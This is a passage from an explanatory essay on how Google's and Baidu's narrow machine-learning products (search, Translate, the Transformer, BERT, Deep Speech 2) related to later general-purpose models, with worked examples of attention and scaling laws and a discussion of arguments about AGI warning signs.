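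The rule has exceptions. No person can estimate the chance of a click to within a fraction of a percent, however long they take, yet software did it well. Anybody can see immediately that a glass on the edge of a table may fall, which was hard for the systems of 2016. But the rule was still a good description of what companies were then building. It also explains the shape of Dean's chart, since a big company has thousands of one-second tasks and can automate them one by one without getting any closer to a system that plans or reasons. Ng thought that rivals could copy software within a year or two but that data was much harder to obtain, so he too expected the lasting advantage to come from resources.

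The one-second rule soon failed as a limit on AI, since general-purpose models now do long software tasks. Counting one-second applications would not have helped anyone predict when that would happen.

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, expected much less from the same boom. His December 2016 blog post *This AI Boom Will Also Bust* started from a computer scientist's remark that most firms that think they want advanced machine learning really need linear regression, a far simpler technique, on cleaned-up data. Hanson compared deep learning to an invention that improves only certain kinds of pipe, so its value depends on how many pipes are of that kind. He argued that most of the money in prediction comes from simple methods on small, tidy datasets. Deep learning, in his view, did not remove the usual obstacles, which are poor data, a shortage of skilled people, and organisations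 that would have to change before they could act on a better prediction. He concluded that the excitement would fade, as it had in earlier decades, without a large effect on jobs.

He was probably right about the typical firm's spreadsheet. But the boom did not fade, and by August 2026 Google's Gemini app, built on its general-purpose model of the same name, had more than 950 million monthly users, according to Pichai and Hassabis (2026), in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Hanson had assumed that every new use would need its own data and its own specialists. A general-purpose model removes much of that cost, because the user only has to describe the task. His argument was a sound one about special-purpose systems, and it would have been hard to see from business adoption alone that something else was coming. (Numbers of users don't settle how much the models add to the economy, which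 was his real subject.)

### Could many narrow services add up to general AI?

Ng and Hanson both assumed that a collection of narrow systems does not amount to general AI. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, disputed this in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He proposed thinking of advanced AI as "comprehensive AI services", whereas most writers on the subject had imagined a single agent that pursues its own or its owner's goals across many situations. A service does a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, with limited time and resources, and then stops.

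The important step in his argument is that developing AI is itself a set of such tasks. Engineers collect data, choose a network design, train it and test it, and software can take over each of these jobs separately. Once software does enough of them, it is in effect a service that makes new services. If someone requests a task that no existing service can do, the development service builds one that can. The whole collection can therefore learn any new task, which is what people usually mean by general intelligence, although no single part is general or needs goals of its own. AI would also improve AI without any single agent rewriting itself.

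On this account, Dean's chart would have been worth watching after all, though the amount of expert work each new directory took would be a better measure. Google was also trying to reduce that work. In Dean's slides, the current recipe for a solution is "ML expertise + data + computation", and the proposed replacement is data and a hundred times the computation. One method was a small example of the process Drexler had in mind. A program generated ten network designs, trained each for a few hours, and used their errors to learn to generate better designs. One design it found beat the standard version on a test of predicting text.

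One objection is that competition will push companies towards agents even if services are safer. Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) had already argued this, on the grounds that systems which can act and choose their own next steps will outperform those that only answer. Software agents that work for hours on their own are now an ordinary product, which supports his argument. Drexler can fairly reply that an agent working on a bounded job for a customer is still a service, but this distinction becomes less reassuring as the jobs become longer and less closely specified.

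Others, such as the AI researcher Richard Ngo, doubted that separate services would be the most capable arrangement. If what a system learns on one task helps it with others, one broad model will beat a collection of narrow ones, and the collection will lose customers. Google's engineers had noticed something similar on a smaller scale. According to High Scalability, they could often replace a whole group of subsystems, and the complicated code that joined them, with one network trained end to end. The same thing later happened to whole products. This may not refute Drexler, since his scheme allows some services to be broad.

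But the broad models came first, and companies then built services out of them. This contradicts the part of his picture in which general ability emerges from many narrow products.

### Fire alarms and canaries

Neither Page's remarks nor Dean's chart seems to have been much use as a warning. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that nothing would be. He began with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Of the students who were alone, 75 percent reported the smoke, but only 10 percent did when two actors sat in the room and ignored it. Yudkowsky argued that people can already tell from smoke that there may be a fire, and that an alarm adds common knowledge. Everybody knows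 that everybody else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

Yudkowsky expected no such moment before AGI. Even inventors can misjudge their own field. In 1901, two years before the Wright brothers flew, Wilbur told Orville that powered flight was fifty years away. Yudkowsky also described asking a panel of prominent AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, they offered a couple of tentative answers. He argued that people who can't say what will remain impossible for two years lack the kind of knowledge needed to recognise the last milestone before AGI.

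Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone were more hopeful in *Artificial Canaries* (2021), named after the birds that warned coal miners of gas. They proposed asking experts which abilities a future system would need and how these depend on each other, then drawing a diagram with arrows from each ability to those it makes possible. An ability with many outgoing arrows is a canary, because progress on it should make many other advances possible. One candidate in their example was flexible memory, the ability to store knowledge and reuse it in new settings. Governments could monitor the canaries and decide in advance how to respond.

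The two arguments are partly about different things. Yudkowsky was concerned with what would make people in general agree that it was time to act, while Cremer and Whittlestone wanted better evidence for those already watching. They conflict over whether experts know enough to draw the diagram. Language models are a problem for the canary method on this point, because training larger models on more text improved many abilities together, in an order that nobody could have predicted from a diagram of separate milestones. The method still seems better than counting projects, since people using it at least have to ask what a new result makes possible. At Google in 2016, they would have looked at whether any one network was taking on new kinds of task rather than at the number of directories.

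Yudkowsky's prediction about agreement has held up well, given the dispute over whether AGI has already arrived.

### What Google's leaders say in 2026

Google's leaders say that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is close. In May 2026 Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, still broadly expected AGI around 2030 but thought 2029 possible, according to an Axios interview quoted by Parekh, in *AI*. In August he wrote to his staff that he felt AGI was "close at hand", and he stopped running the laboratory day to day to concentrate on what AGI would mean. The DeepMind Institute, which Google DeepMind launched in September to publish essays on the subject, introduces itself with "As we near AGI". Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now runs the laboratory, told the Financial Times in November that Google was back among the leaders and would speed up its work on AGI,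 according to 이 (2026), in *구글 딥마인드 수장 “AI 선두권 복귀”…AGI 개발 속도*.

Sergey Brin, Google's other co-founder, thinks the missing piece for AGI is the physical world rather than language, according to Liang (2026) in *Google co-founder says AGI's missing piece is the physical world, not language*. Hassabis made a similar point in Semafor's *Google exec Demis Hassabis predicts we're at the foothills of the singularity*, suggesting that models that generate video could be a route to it. Both disagree with OpenAI's president, who said in September that AGI was already here. All of these people have products to sell and investors to impress, so their statements alone are weak evidence, as Page's were, but their models are much better evidence than anything Page could point to in 2000.

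Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reports that Dean left Google in August to start Discovery Loop, a company that aims to automate machine learning research and will first use its system to improve its own AI designs. This continues the work in his 2017 slides. Axios adds that people at the leading laboratories still choose the research goals and check the results.

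Search is changing in the way Page described, but through a general-purpose model rather than a ranking system widened until it could answer any question. Google trained Gemini first and then put it into search, where it writes answers in ordinary language. Haynes (2026), in *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call*, describes the AI features and the traditional results as merging into a single product.

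## Google Translate and the Transformer

Google Translate is a clearer example than search of how a narrow product can be connected to general AI. The service opened in 2006 and has remained a translation tool, though Google replaced its phrase-based statistical system with neural networks and later brought in Gemini models. In 2017, Google researchers working on translation designed the Transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all large language models.

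### Translation by counting phrases

The first system treated translation as a choice among candidate sentences. To put a French sentence f into English, it looked for the English sentence e with the highest value of

P(e) × P(f | e)

The first factor, which comes from a language model, is the probability of e as a piece of English, regardless of f. The second factor is the probability that a translator would turn e into f. Engineers estimated it from texts that exist in both languages, such as United Nations proceedings. If f is "vin rouge", the second factor may be as high for "wine red" as for "red wine". The first factor then determines the choice, because people write "red wine" far more often.

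A language model of this kind needs text in only one language, which the web supplies in huge amounts. *Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (Brants, Popat and colleagues, 2007) describes one that Google trained on up to 2 trillion words and punctuation marks. It stored up to 300 billion n-grams, which are short sequences of words, and how often each occurred. If "I really like this" occurs 1,000 times and "I really like this restaurant" occurs 17 times, the model gives "restaurant" a 1.7 percent probability of following the first phrase.

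Most possible five-word sequences never occur, even in trillions of words. Brants, Popat and colleagues (2008) explain in a patent application with the same title that when a sequence was missing, the program dropped the first word, looked up the shorter sequence and multiplied the result by a penalty. This method, which they called "Stupid Backoff", took little computation and worked nearly as well as the standard one.

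Jeff Dean described the launch in *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer*, an episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast. Google's translation researchers had won a contest run by DARPA, the American military's research agency, with a system that took 12 hours to translate a sentence. The system made about 100,000 disk lookups for each word. Dean spent two or three months compressing the n-grams to fit in the memory of 200 machines, which cut the time to about a tenth of a second.

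Like a modern large language model, this model predicted the next word from the words before it and learned from trillions of words. Dean's profile page, *Jeffrey Dean*, lists it as having 300 billion parameters, more than GPT-3's 175 billion. In a post for Translate's twentieth anniversary, Dean (2026) wrote that its translations had improved with more data and computation in a "scaling-law-like" way.

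But each of the n-gram model's parameters recorded the frequency of one exact sequence of words. Its count for "I really like this restaurant" did not help it with "we truly love that café", and it used nothing more than four words back. Google reused such models to suggest completions as people typed, but they were otherwise not very general, so their number of parameters was a very misleading sign of general AI. Noam Shazeer, who worked on language models at Google from its early years, told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he never felt n-gram models would "be" artificial intelligence.

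### The neural system of 2016

In November 2016 Google switched much of Translate's traffic to a neural network, which Wu, Schuster and colleagues describe in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016). An encoder turned each piece of the source sentence into a vector. A decoder then wrote the translation one piece at a time, using a mechanism called attention to draw on different parts of the source at each step. The encoder and decoder had eight layers each, and engineers trained them together on sentences paired with their translations.

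The pieces were often parts of words, so the system could process words that were not in its training data. Google had first developed this way of splitting text for speech recognition in Japanese and Korean. Its reuse in translation was a modest example of a method moving from one product to another, and language models still split text in similar ways.

People fluent in both languages rated the translations from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect). For English into Spanish, the old system averaged 4.89, the new one 5.43 and human translators 5.50. For Chinese into English, the averages were 3.69, 4.26 and 4.64. Wu and colleagues described such results as a 60 percent cut in translation errors, but that figure is the share of the ratings gap between the old system and human translators that the new system closed, not a count of errors. For Chinese into English, for example, it is (4.26 − 3.69) /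 (4.64 − 3.69) = 0.60. The test sentences were fairly simple, came from Wikipedia and news sites, and were rated without context.

Researchers more often use an automatic score called BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many words and short phrases a translation shares with a human one. Even within translation, a higher BLEU score didn't always mean better translations. When Wu and colleagues trained their network to raise the score directly, it rose from 40.35 to 41.16 on English into French, but the human rating fell from 4.46 to 4.44. They left this training out when they tested the system on Google's own data.

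Users noticed the change at once. *The Great A.I. Awakening* describes a Japanese professor who translated a Hemingway passage into Japanese, then used Google Translate to turn it back into English. The old system had produced "Whether the leopard had what the demand at that altitude", while the new one produced "No one has ever explained what leopard wanted at that altitude". The conversion took nine months and more than a hundred people, and the improvement roughly equalled all the old system's gains over its lifetime.

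Translate then had more than 500 million monthly users, and running a deep network for all of them was expensive. Dean credits Google's own chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), with making the launch feasible. According to his profile page, the first version did 30 to 80 times as much work per watt as the ordinary processors and graphics chips (GPUs) of the time. It could only run already trained networks, but later versions also train them, and Google now uses TPUs for its general-purpose models. Translate therefore helped to justify hardware that general AI later needed.

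### Languages never paired in training

Google Translate supported more than 100 languages, so a separate model for every pair would have meant about 10,000 models. *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System* (Johnson, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) describes a simple way to use one model for several pairs. The researchers mixed the training data for those pairs and put a marker at the start of each input sentence to indicate the target language. They did not change the design of the network.

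One model with 255 million parameters could handle 12 language pairs that had previously needed 12 separate models with a total of 3 billion parameters. Its BLEU scores were 5.6 percent lower than theirs on average. Enlarging it to 650 million parameters reduced the gap to 2.5 percent.

The more interesting result was zero-shot translation, which is translation between two languages that were never paired in the model's training data. Johnson and colleagues trained one model on Portuguese to English and English to Spanish, then had it translate Portuguese to Spanish. They trained a second model on both pairs in both directions.

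| System for Portuguese into Spanish | Direct Portuguese–Spanish examples | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Older phrase-based system, going through English | none | 28.99 |
| Neural systems, going through English | none | 30.91 |
| One model trained on two directions | none | 21.62 |
| One model trained on four directions | none | 24.75 |
| The four-direction model after a little direct training | a small amount | 31.77 |
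| A model trained only on this pair | all available | 31.50 |

Zero-shot translation worked, but translating through English worked better, and the gap was wider for unrelated languages. From Spanish into Japanese, zero-shot translation scored 9.14, while translation through English scored 18.00. The last two rows of the table may matter more, since the multilingual model needed only about a tenth of the direct examples to match a model built for that language pair.

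Johnson and colleagues also looked for signs that the network represented meaning in a form common to all its languages. They took 74 sentences that existed in English, Japanese and Korean, had a model translate each into the other two languages, and plotted the vectors it produced while translating. The vectors grouped by meaning rather than by language. Results from the Portuguese–Spanish model suggested that the representation was only partly shared. Many of that model's zero-shot translations lay in a separate region, and those tended to have lower scores.

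For new language pairs, this result came close to the transfer milestone that researchers had described to the American government that year. The experiment gave no evidence that the model would help with Russian poetry, the researchers' other example.

### How attention works

The 2016 system was a recurrent network, which processes a sentence one word at a time, carrying a running summary from each word to the next. It can't process the fiftieth word until it has finished the forty-ninth. Information about an early word must also pass through many steps to affect a late one.

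Attention was first used to address the second problem, because it lets the decoder look back directly at any word of the source. *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (Luong, Pham and Manning, 2015) reported that attention added 5.0 BLEU points to a recurrent translation system. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, June 2017) introduced the Transformer, which kept attention but removed recurrence.

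The word "bank" can mean a riverside or a lender. To work out a new vector for it in the headline "River bank flooded", the network starts with one vector for each word and multiplies each vector by three tables of learned numbers, which gives every word a query, a key and a value. The network compares the query of "bank" with the keys of all three words to calculate how much each word should count. Each word then contributes the information in its value to the new vector in that proportion.

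In this made-up example the query of "bank" is (2, 0, 1, 0).

| Word | Key | Query × key | Divided by 2 | Exponential | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| river | (1, 0, 2, 0) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | (1, 0) |
| bank | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | (0, 1) |
| flooded | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | (1, 1) |

1. To compare a query with a key, the network multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds the results. For "river" this gives 2×1 + 0×0 + 1×2 + 0×0 = 4.
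2. It divides each result by the square root of the length of the key. The keys here have four numbers, so it divides by 2.
3. It turns the results into weights that add up to 1. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each result and divides by the total, 11.11. This step is called softmax.
4. It adds up the values in proportion to the weights: 0.67 × (1, 0) + 0.24 × (0, 1) + 0.09 × (1, 1) = (0.76, 0.33).

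The new vector for "bank" contains more from "river" than from "bank" itself, so later layers can treat the word as meaning a riverside. Training produces this connection, without anyone programming it, by adjusting the three tables until the network's predictions improve.

The network does the same for every word at once. If the queries are the rows of a table Q, the keys the rows of K and the values the rows of V, the whole calculation is

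Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

where dₖ is the length of a key and QKᵀ contains every query multiplied by every key. Without the division, long vectors would produce very large results. Softmax would then give almost all the weight to one word, and training would have little to adjust.

Vaswani and colleagues ran eight such calculations in parallel in each layer, each with its own learned tables, so that they could pick up different relations. Some of them linked the verb "making" to "more difficult", several words later. Attention alone does not account for word order, so the network also adds a pattern of numbers to each word's vector to mark the word's position. The encoder and the decoder each have six layers, in which attention alternates with a small ordinary network that processes each word separately.

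### Why it suited parallel chips

A recurrent layer processes a sentence one word at a time, so longer sentences take more sequential steps. An attention layer takes the same small number of sequential steps for a sentence of any length, because QKᵀ is a single multiplication of two tables. GPUs and TPUs are very good at this because they carry out thousands of multiplications at the same time. Shazeer gave a more general reason on the Dwarkesh Podcast, which is that modern chips do arithmetic quickly but move data slowly, and multiplying large tables involves a lot of arithmetic for each number moved.

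The decoder also gains from this during training. The correct translation is already known, so the program can train the decoder to predict every word in one pass, as long as it hides the later words from each prediction. In use, the decoder still has to write one word at a time. A drawback of the design is that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. A text of 20 words needs 400 comparisons in each attention calculation, while one of 2,000 words needs 4 million.

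On a standard test of English-to-German translation, the larger of two Transformers scored 28.4 BLEU. The best earlier result, from several models combined, was 26.4. On English to French, it scored 41.8 (the paper also gives 41.0 in one place), against 40.6 for the best earlier single model. It trained for three and a half days on eight GPUs. The smaller Transformer trained in 12 hours and beat every earlier system on German, with 27.3. It used about a seventh of the computation needed to train a single-model version of Google's 2016 system, which scored 24.6.

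### First tests beyond translation

Vaswani and colleagues also tried the Transformer on parsing, which means dividing a sentence into nested grammatical phrases. They trained a new four-layer network on about 40,000 sentences from the Wall Street Journal and changed few of the settings they had used for translation. The network scored 91.3 out of 100 on the usual measure, and 92.7 when it was also trained on 17 million sentences that existing software had parsed. The best earlier parser had scored 93.3.

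The Transformer parsed sentences well for a design that nobody had tuned for grammar, and earlier recurrent translation networks had done poorly when trained on so few examples. But the translation model had not learned to parse; the researchers had trained a second model of the same design from scratch. The test was therefore evidence about the method and had no bearing on whether the system was becoming general.

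In a more ambitious project published the same month, seven of the Transformer's eight authors trained a single network on eight tasks at once: recognising speech, labelling photographs, captioning them, parsing, and translating in four directions (Kaiser, Gomez and colleagues, 2017, *One Model To Learn Them All*). Small separate networks converted sound, pictures and text into a common form and back, and a large shared part did most of the processing. A marker indicated the task, much as one had indicated the language in the multilingual translator.

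The model could do all eight tasks, but not as well as specialised systems. Its top five guesses included the right label for a photograph 86 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent for the best system. Its BLEU score for translating English into French was 30.5, compared with 40.5 for the best system. Kaiser and colleagues had spent little time tuning the model and expected the gap to shrink.

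They also compared it with copies of the same network trained on one task each. Training on all the tasks lowered accuracy on photographs from 67 to 66 percent on a stricter measure, but it helped where data was scarce. The share of sentences parsed without any mistake rose from 11.7 to 14.5 percent. Adding only photographs to the parsing data raised it to 12.7 percent, which is a small gain, but photographs have no obvious connection with grammar.

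This system's performance was unimpressive, but it handled a wider range of tasks than any other Google system described so far. It was still special-purpose, because its engineers had chosen all eight tasks in advance.

### Predicting text instead of translating

General-purpose models came from training networks to predict missing or following words instead of to translate. This kind of training can use any text, whereas a translation model learns from pairs of sentences, which are limited. The public collection for English and French had 36 million pairs.

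In June 2018 OpenAI presented its first GPT model, which used only the decoder half of the Transformer. The researchers trained it to predict the next word in a large collection of books. This required little change to the design, because the decoder already predicted each word of a translation from the words before it. They then trained the model briefly on labelled examples of each task.

Google followed that October with *BERT*, in which Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) kept the encoder half. They hid some of the words in a passage and trained the network to fill them in from the words on both sides. This stage, called pretraining, needed no labels. To adapt the network to a particular task, they added one output layer and trained the whole model a little more. BERT set new records on eleven language tasks, including answering questions about a passage and judging whether one sentence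 follows from another. On GLUE, a collection of language tests, it raised the best score by 7.7 points to 80.5.

Before BERT, each of these tasks usually had its own network design. Now one method replaced several across much of language processing, another of the 2016 milestones. BERT was not yet general-purpose, because each new task still required labelled examples and produced a separate adapted copy. Two years later, GPT-3 could attempt new tasks without retraining.

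Translate itself did not develop into general AI. Its 2016 network never answered a question or summarised an article, and more training on sentence pairs probably would not have enabled it to. General AI came from outside the product. Yao (2026), in *Celebrating 20 years of Google Translate*, says that Gemini models now help Translate with idioms and slang and let it interpret live conversations through headphones. Translate covers almost 250 languages, and more than a billion people use Google to translate each month.

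### What an observer could have known

At the end of 2016, most public discussion of Translate was about how fluent it had become. *The Great A.I. Awakening* suggested that fluent translation laid the foundation for a machine that could hold a conversation. Members of Google Brain believed such a machine would be on its way to becoming a generally intelligent assistant. Pichai was more careful, and distinguished Google's AI at the time from artificial general intelligence, which he described as a general tool for general purposes.

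Google Brain's members were broadly right about where language technology was heading. But more fluent translation was weak evidence for their view, because it showed improvement at one task rather than an ability to do more kinds of task. Zero-shot translation was better evidence, because the model translated between language pairs for which it had no direct examples. This was still only translation, and a careful observer would have wanted to see the same ability to go beyond the training examples in other kinds of task.

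The Transformer was harder to judge in 2017. "Attention Is All You Need" reported a gain of two BLEU points, which looked like ordinary progress, and attention had brought a larger gain in 2015. The rest of the paper was more informative. The design worked for parsing with little adjustment, took little computation to train, and performed better in larger versions. The paper also described plans to apply it to images, audio and video. Yet recurrent networks had also spread from translation to speech and parsing, and they did not become the basis of general-purpose models. These signs should have raised an observer's estimate of the Transformer's reach somewhat, perhaps enough to expect it to take over language processing.

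To predict today's models from Google's translation work, an observer would also have had to believe that a network trained to predict enough text would learn many other skills. Hardly any evidence for that existed before 2018, so someone could reasonably have followed all of Google's translation papers without foreseeing these models.

Translate was also not much help in predicting which company would develop more general AI first. Google published the Transformer, and a year later OpenAI, which had no translation service, used it in GPT.

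### Whether the objective mattered more than the product

One could object that this history gives translation too much credit, because the decisive idea was to train on text prediction, which owed nothing to Translate. Shazeer's account supports this. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that next-word prediction had struck him as "the best problem in the world", because it is simple to state and the web has almost unlimited examples. He called it "AI complete", the term that Page had used about search. Text prediction also brought some benefit without the Transformer. Early in 2018, before GPT, another group improved results on several language tasks by pretraining a recurrent network on it.

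Google's n-gram model is the best evidence on the other side. In 2007 it was already predicting text and had trillions of words to learn from, but it stayed narrow because it could only count sequences. Text prediction became powerful when researchers combined it with a network that could relate words of similar meaning, connect distant parts of a text, and train quickly on parallel chips. The Transformer could do all of this, but when researchers trained it only to translate, it only translated. General-purpose models seem to have needed both the text-prediction objective and an efficient network, and I don't see a good way to tell which contributed more.

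The objection is more convincing when applied to Translate as a product. Attention came out of university research on translation. Vaswani and colleagues trained the Transformer on public data with eight GPUs, which many laboratories could have afforded, and didn't need Google's users or its private collections of text. Łukasz Kaiser was the only one of the eight researchers who had also co-written the paper on the 2016 system. The product gave Google a reason to employ such people and to build TPUs, but the method came from a research problem that other laboratories were also working on.

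Translation was a good problem for this purpose because, like many other language tasks, it takes a whole text as input and produces a whole text as output. A network that does this well needs few changes to summarise a report or answer a question. Google's advert system only had to estimate the probability of a click, so improving it gave engineers no reason to build a network that could write.

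## Speech recognition at Baidu and Google

Speech was one of the first areas in which deep learning clearly beat older methods, and by 2015 both Baidu and Google were putting neural speech recognisers into their products. Neither company's recogniser became a general system. But researchers at Baidu noticed that error fell in a regular way as networks grew larger and got more data. Google's engineers, worried about the cost of voice search, built the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), a chip that later ran Google Translate's neural network. Both the pattern and the chip later became very important to general-purpose models.

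### How Deep Speech 2 worked

Older speech recognisers were chains of separately built parts. One part extracted features from the sound, another matched them to the basic sounds of a language, and others handled pronunciation, likely word sequences and differences between speakers. Much of this had to change for each new language. *Deep Speech 2* (Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues, 2015) replaced most of the chain with a single neural network. The work was done in Andrew Ng's group at Baidu's Silicon Valley laboratory.

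The network's input is a spectrogram, a table of how much energy the sound has at each pitch in each short slice of time. At each step, the network gives a probability to every letter, a space, an apostrophe and a "blank", which means no new letter. Transcripts don't record when a speaker said each letter, so the training program has to allow for every possible timing. With three steps, and "_" standing for a blank, the sequences "hhi", "hii", "_hi", "h_i" and "hi_" all become "hi" once the program merges repeated letters and removes blanks. The program adds up the probabilities of all five and adjusts the network's parameters to raise the total. In use, a separate language model helps choose among the likely transcripts.

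Little in this design is specific to English. When the researchers replaced the letters with Chinese characters and trained a new network on Mandarin recordings, it had an error rate of 3.7 percent on 100 short utterances, compared with 4.0 percent for five people working together. In English, the system beat paid transcribers on three of four tests that used recordings of people reading aloud. On recordings from noisy places such as buses and cafés, it got 21.8 percent of the words wrong, compared with 11.8 percent for the transcribers.

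Baidu made few claims for this work beyond speech recognition. Amodei and colleagues called their system a significant step towards a single recogniser for every situation in which people can understand speech. Ng told Fortune (2015) that computers that think like people were "much further off than some people think", and he put speech recognition in the same category as spam filtering. According to Y Combinator (2017), the laboratory's stated aim was to develop technologies that would affect at least 100 million people.

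The paper's most important result for later AI was in a small table near the end. The researchers trained the same network on random samples of their English data and measured the share of words it got wrong.

| Hours of training speech | Words wrong, ordinary recordings | Words wrong, noisy recordings |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 29.23% | 50.97% |
| 1,200 | 13.80% | 22.99% |
| 2,400 | 11.65% | 20.41% |
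| 6,000 | 9.51% | 15.90% |
| 12,000 | 8.46% | 13.59% |

Amodei and colleagues reported that each tenfold increase in data cut the error by about 40 percent. On ordinary recordings, the first tenfold increase cut it by 53 percent and the second by 39 percent, so their figure fits the second better. The slowdown may have occurred because the network had 68 million parameters throughout, and a network of fixed size can't keep benefiting from more data. With all the data, enlarging one design from 18 million to 100 million parameters lowered its error from 10.59 to 7.78 percent.

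Few groups could have run these experiments in 2015. About 8,600 of the roughly 12,000 hours of speech came from Baidu's own collections. Training one model would have taken three to six weeks on a single GPU, so the team wrote software that spread the work over 8 or 16 GPUs, which cut the time to three to five days.

### What Amodei noticed

Dario Amodei, a biophysicist by training, joined Baidu in late 2014 and is now chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in November 2024 (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*), he recalled that people in the field mostly thought they were missing the right algorithms. As a newcomer, he tried simpler things, such as adding layers and data and training for longer, and the speech recogniser kept improving. He said he had not measured this precisely and first thought it might be "one particular quirk" of speech.

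Amodei gave more background in a 2023 interview, Patel's *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*. His assignment was to make the best speech recogniser he could, and he had plenty of data and GPUs, whereas an academic researcher would have been under pressure to come up with a clever new idea. Between 2014 and 2017 he saw the same pattern in other work, including the computer game Dota and robotics. OpenAI's first GPT model, which he called "sort of halfway to everywhere", convinced him about language because a little further training could adapt it to many tasks.

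These are memories from nine or ten years later, and Amodei's company depends on the idea they describe. The 2015 paper supports the main point. It contains the measurements and concludes that speech systems would keep improving with more labelled data. It doesn't extend that conclusion to general AI, and Amodei says he didn't either at the time.

Patel asked why so few people who knew about the progress in speech had drawn the larger conclusion. Amodei answered that most of them were concentrating on the problem in front of them, but also that his own interest in scaling "may just have been random". Chance deserves some weight as an explanation, because other researchers surely extrapolated from patterns that led nowhere, and interviewers rarely ask them about it.

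### The same curve in four tasks

Baidu then tested whether the pattern held more generally. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) covered translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech. Two of the researchers, Sharan Narang and Greg Diamos, had worked on Deep Speech 2. For each task, the team trained a leading network design on a small fraction of the available data, then increased the data in steps, roughly doubling it each time. At each step they looked for the network size that gave the lowest error. The experiments used the equivalent of about 50 years of computing on one GPU.

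In every task, once there was enough data for the network to do better than guessing, the error followed a power law:

ε(m) = α m^β

Here ε is the error on new examples and m is the number of training examples. The constant α depends on the task and the network design, and β is a negative number that sets how fast the error falls. Doubling the data multiplies the error by 2^β, however much data there was to begin with, because α(2m)^β = 2^β × αm^β.

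For speech, β was about −0.299, so doubling the data should multiply the error rate by 2^−0.299, or about 0.81. A recogniser that gets 10 percent of characters wrong should get 8.1 percent wrong with twice the data and 6.6 percent wrong with four times as much. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the exponents Hestness and colleagues reported.

| Task | Measure of error | β | Fall in error when data doubles | Data needed to halve the error |
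|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | wrong first guesses | −0.309 | 19% | 9 times |
| Speech recognition | wrong characters | −0.299 | 19% | 10 times |
| Translation | wrong words or word pieces | −0.128 | 8% | 225 times |
| Predicting the next character | loss | −0.094 | 6% | 1,600 times |
| Predicting the next word | loss | −0.066 | 4% | 36,000 times |

(Loss measures how little probability the model gave to the text that actually came next.) The rows are not strictly comparable, because β depends on how one counts errors. For images, β was −0.309 when only the network's first guess counted, but −0.488 when any of its top five guesses could be right. The largest numbers in the last column also come from extending the curves far beyond the data, which spanned only a factor of 100 to 1,000 for each task.

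Better network designs lowered α but left β almost unchanged. For two speech recognisers with quite different designs, β was −0.299 and −0.296. A better design therefore reduced error by a one-time percentage, and adding data continued to reduce it at the same rate. Hestness and colleagues expected the curves to flatten eventually, for example because some labels are wrong, but none of the four tasks had reached that point.

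They recommended that product teams use the curves to find faults in a model, decide whether to collect more data and plan hardware purchases. Anyone who had used the same table to guess which task would lead to general AI would probably have guessed wrong, because language modelling had the flattest curve. The paper correctly warned that language models would need far more data to improve much, but the web could supply that data.

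### What a shared curve is evidence of

In 2015, the regular fall in error in Baidu's speech results could plausibly have come from something about recorded speech or something about neural networks in general. Even a perfect speech recogniser would have fitted both explanations equally well. Results from images and translation can distinguish between them, because a quirk of speech gives no reason to expect the same curve in those tasks.

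Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the general explanation gives each of the other three tasks a 90 percent chance of showing the curve, and the quirk explanation gives each a 30 percent chance. Each task that shows the curve has a likelihood ratio of 3, and all three together have a ratio of 27 if they are independent. They weren't fully independent, because one team chose the tasks and picked ones with large datasets on which deep learning already did well. The result was still much better evidence than Google's count of project directories, because it showed a specific mathematical relation across different kinds of data and different networks, and that relation could easily have failed to hold.

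But using a general method does not make a system general. Hestness and colleagues trained a separate network for each task, and ten times as much recorded speech would not have improved the translation network.

An appendix to their paper gives an extreme example, a simple program that estimates a coin's chance of landing heads by counting past flips. For a fair coin, its average error after m flips is about 0.4/√m, which is 4 percentage points after 100 flips and 2 points after 400. This error also follows a power law, with β = −0.5, and falls more steeply than any curve in the table, even though the program can only count. Researchers have also fitted such curves to recommendation systems, as the survey *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) notes, and those are special-purpose too.

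### From speech to language models

Researchers now call these relations scaling laws. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) called Baidu's 2017 results "strikingly consistent" but objected that they gave no way to predict how well a particular network would do. The best-known scaling laws for language come from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), which named Baidu's study among the closest earlier work. Most of the team worked at OpenAI, including Amodei, who guided the project.

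Kaplan and colleagues trained Transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. They measured the loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If p is 1/10 the loss is 2.30, and if p is 1/5 it is 1.61. The loss followed three laws:

L(N) = (N꜀/N)^0.076

L(D) = (D꜀/D)^0.095

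L(C) = (C꜀/C)^0.050

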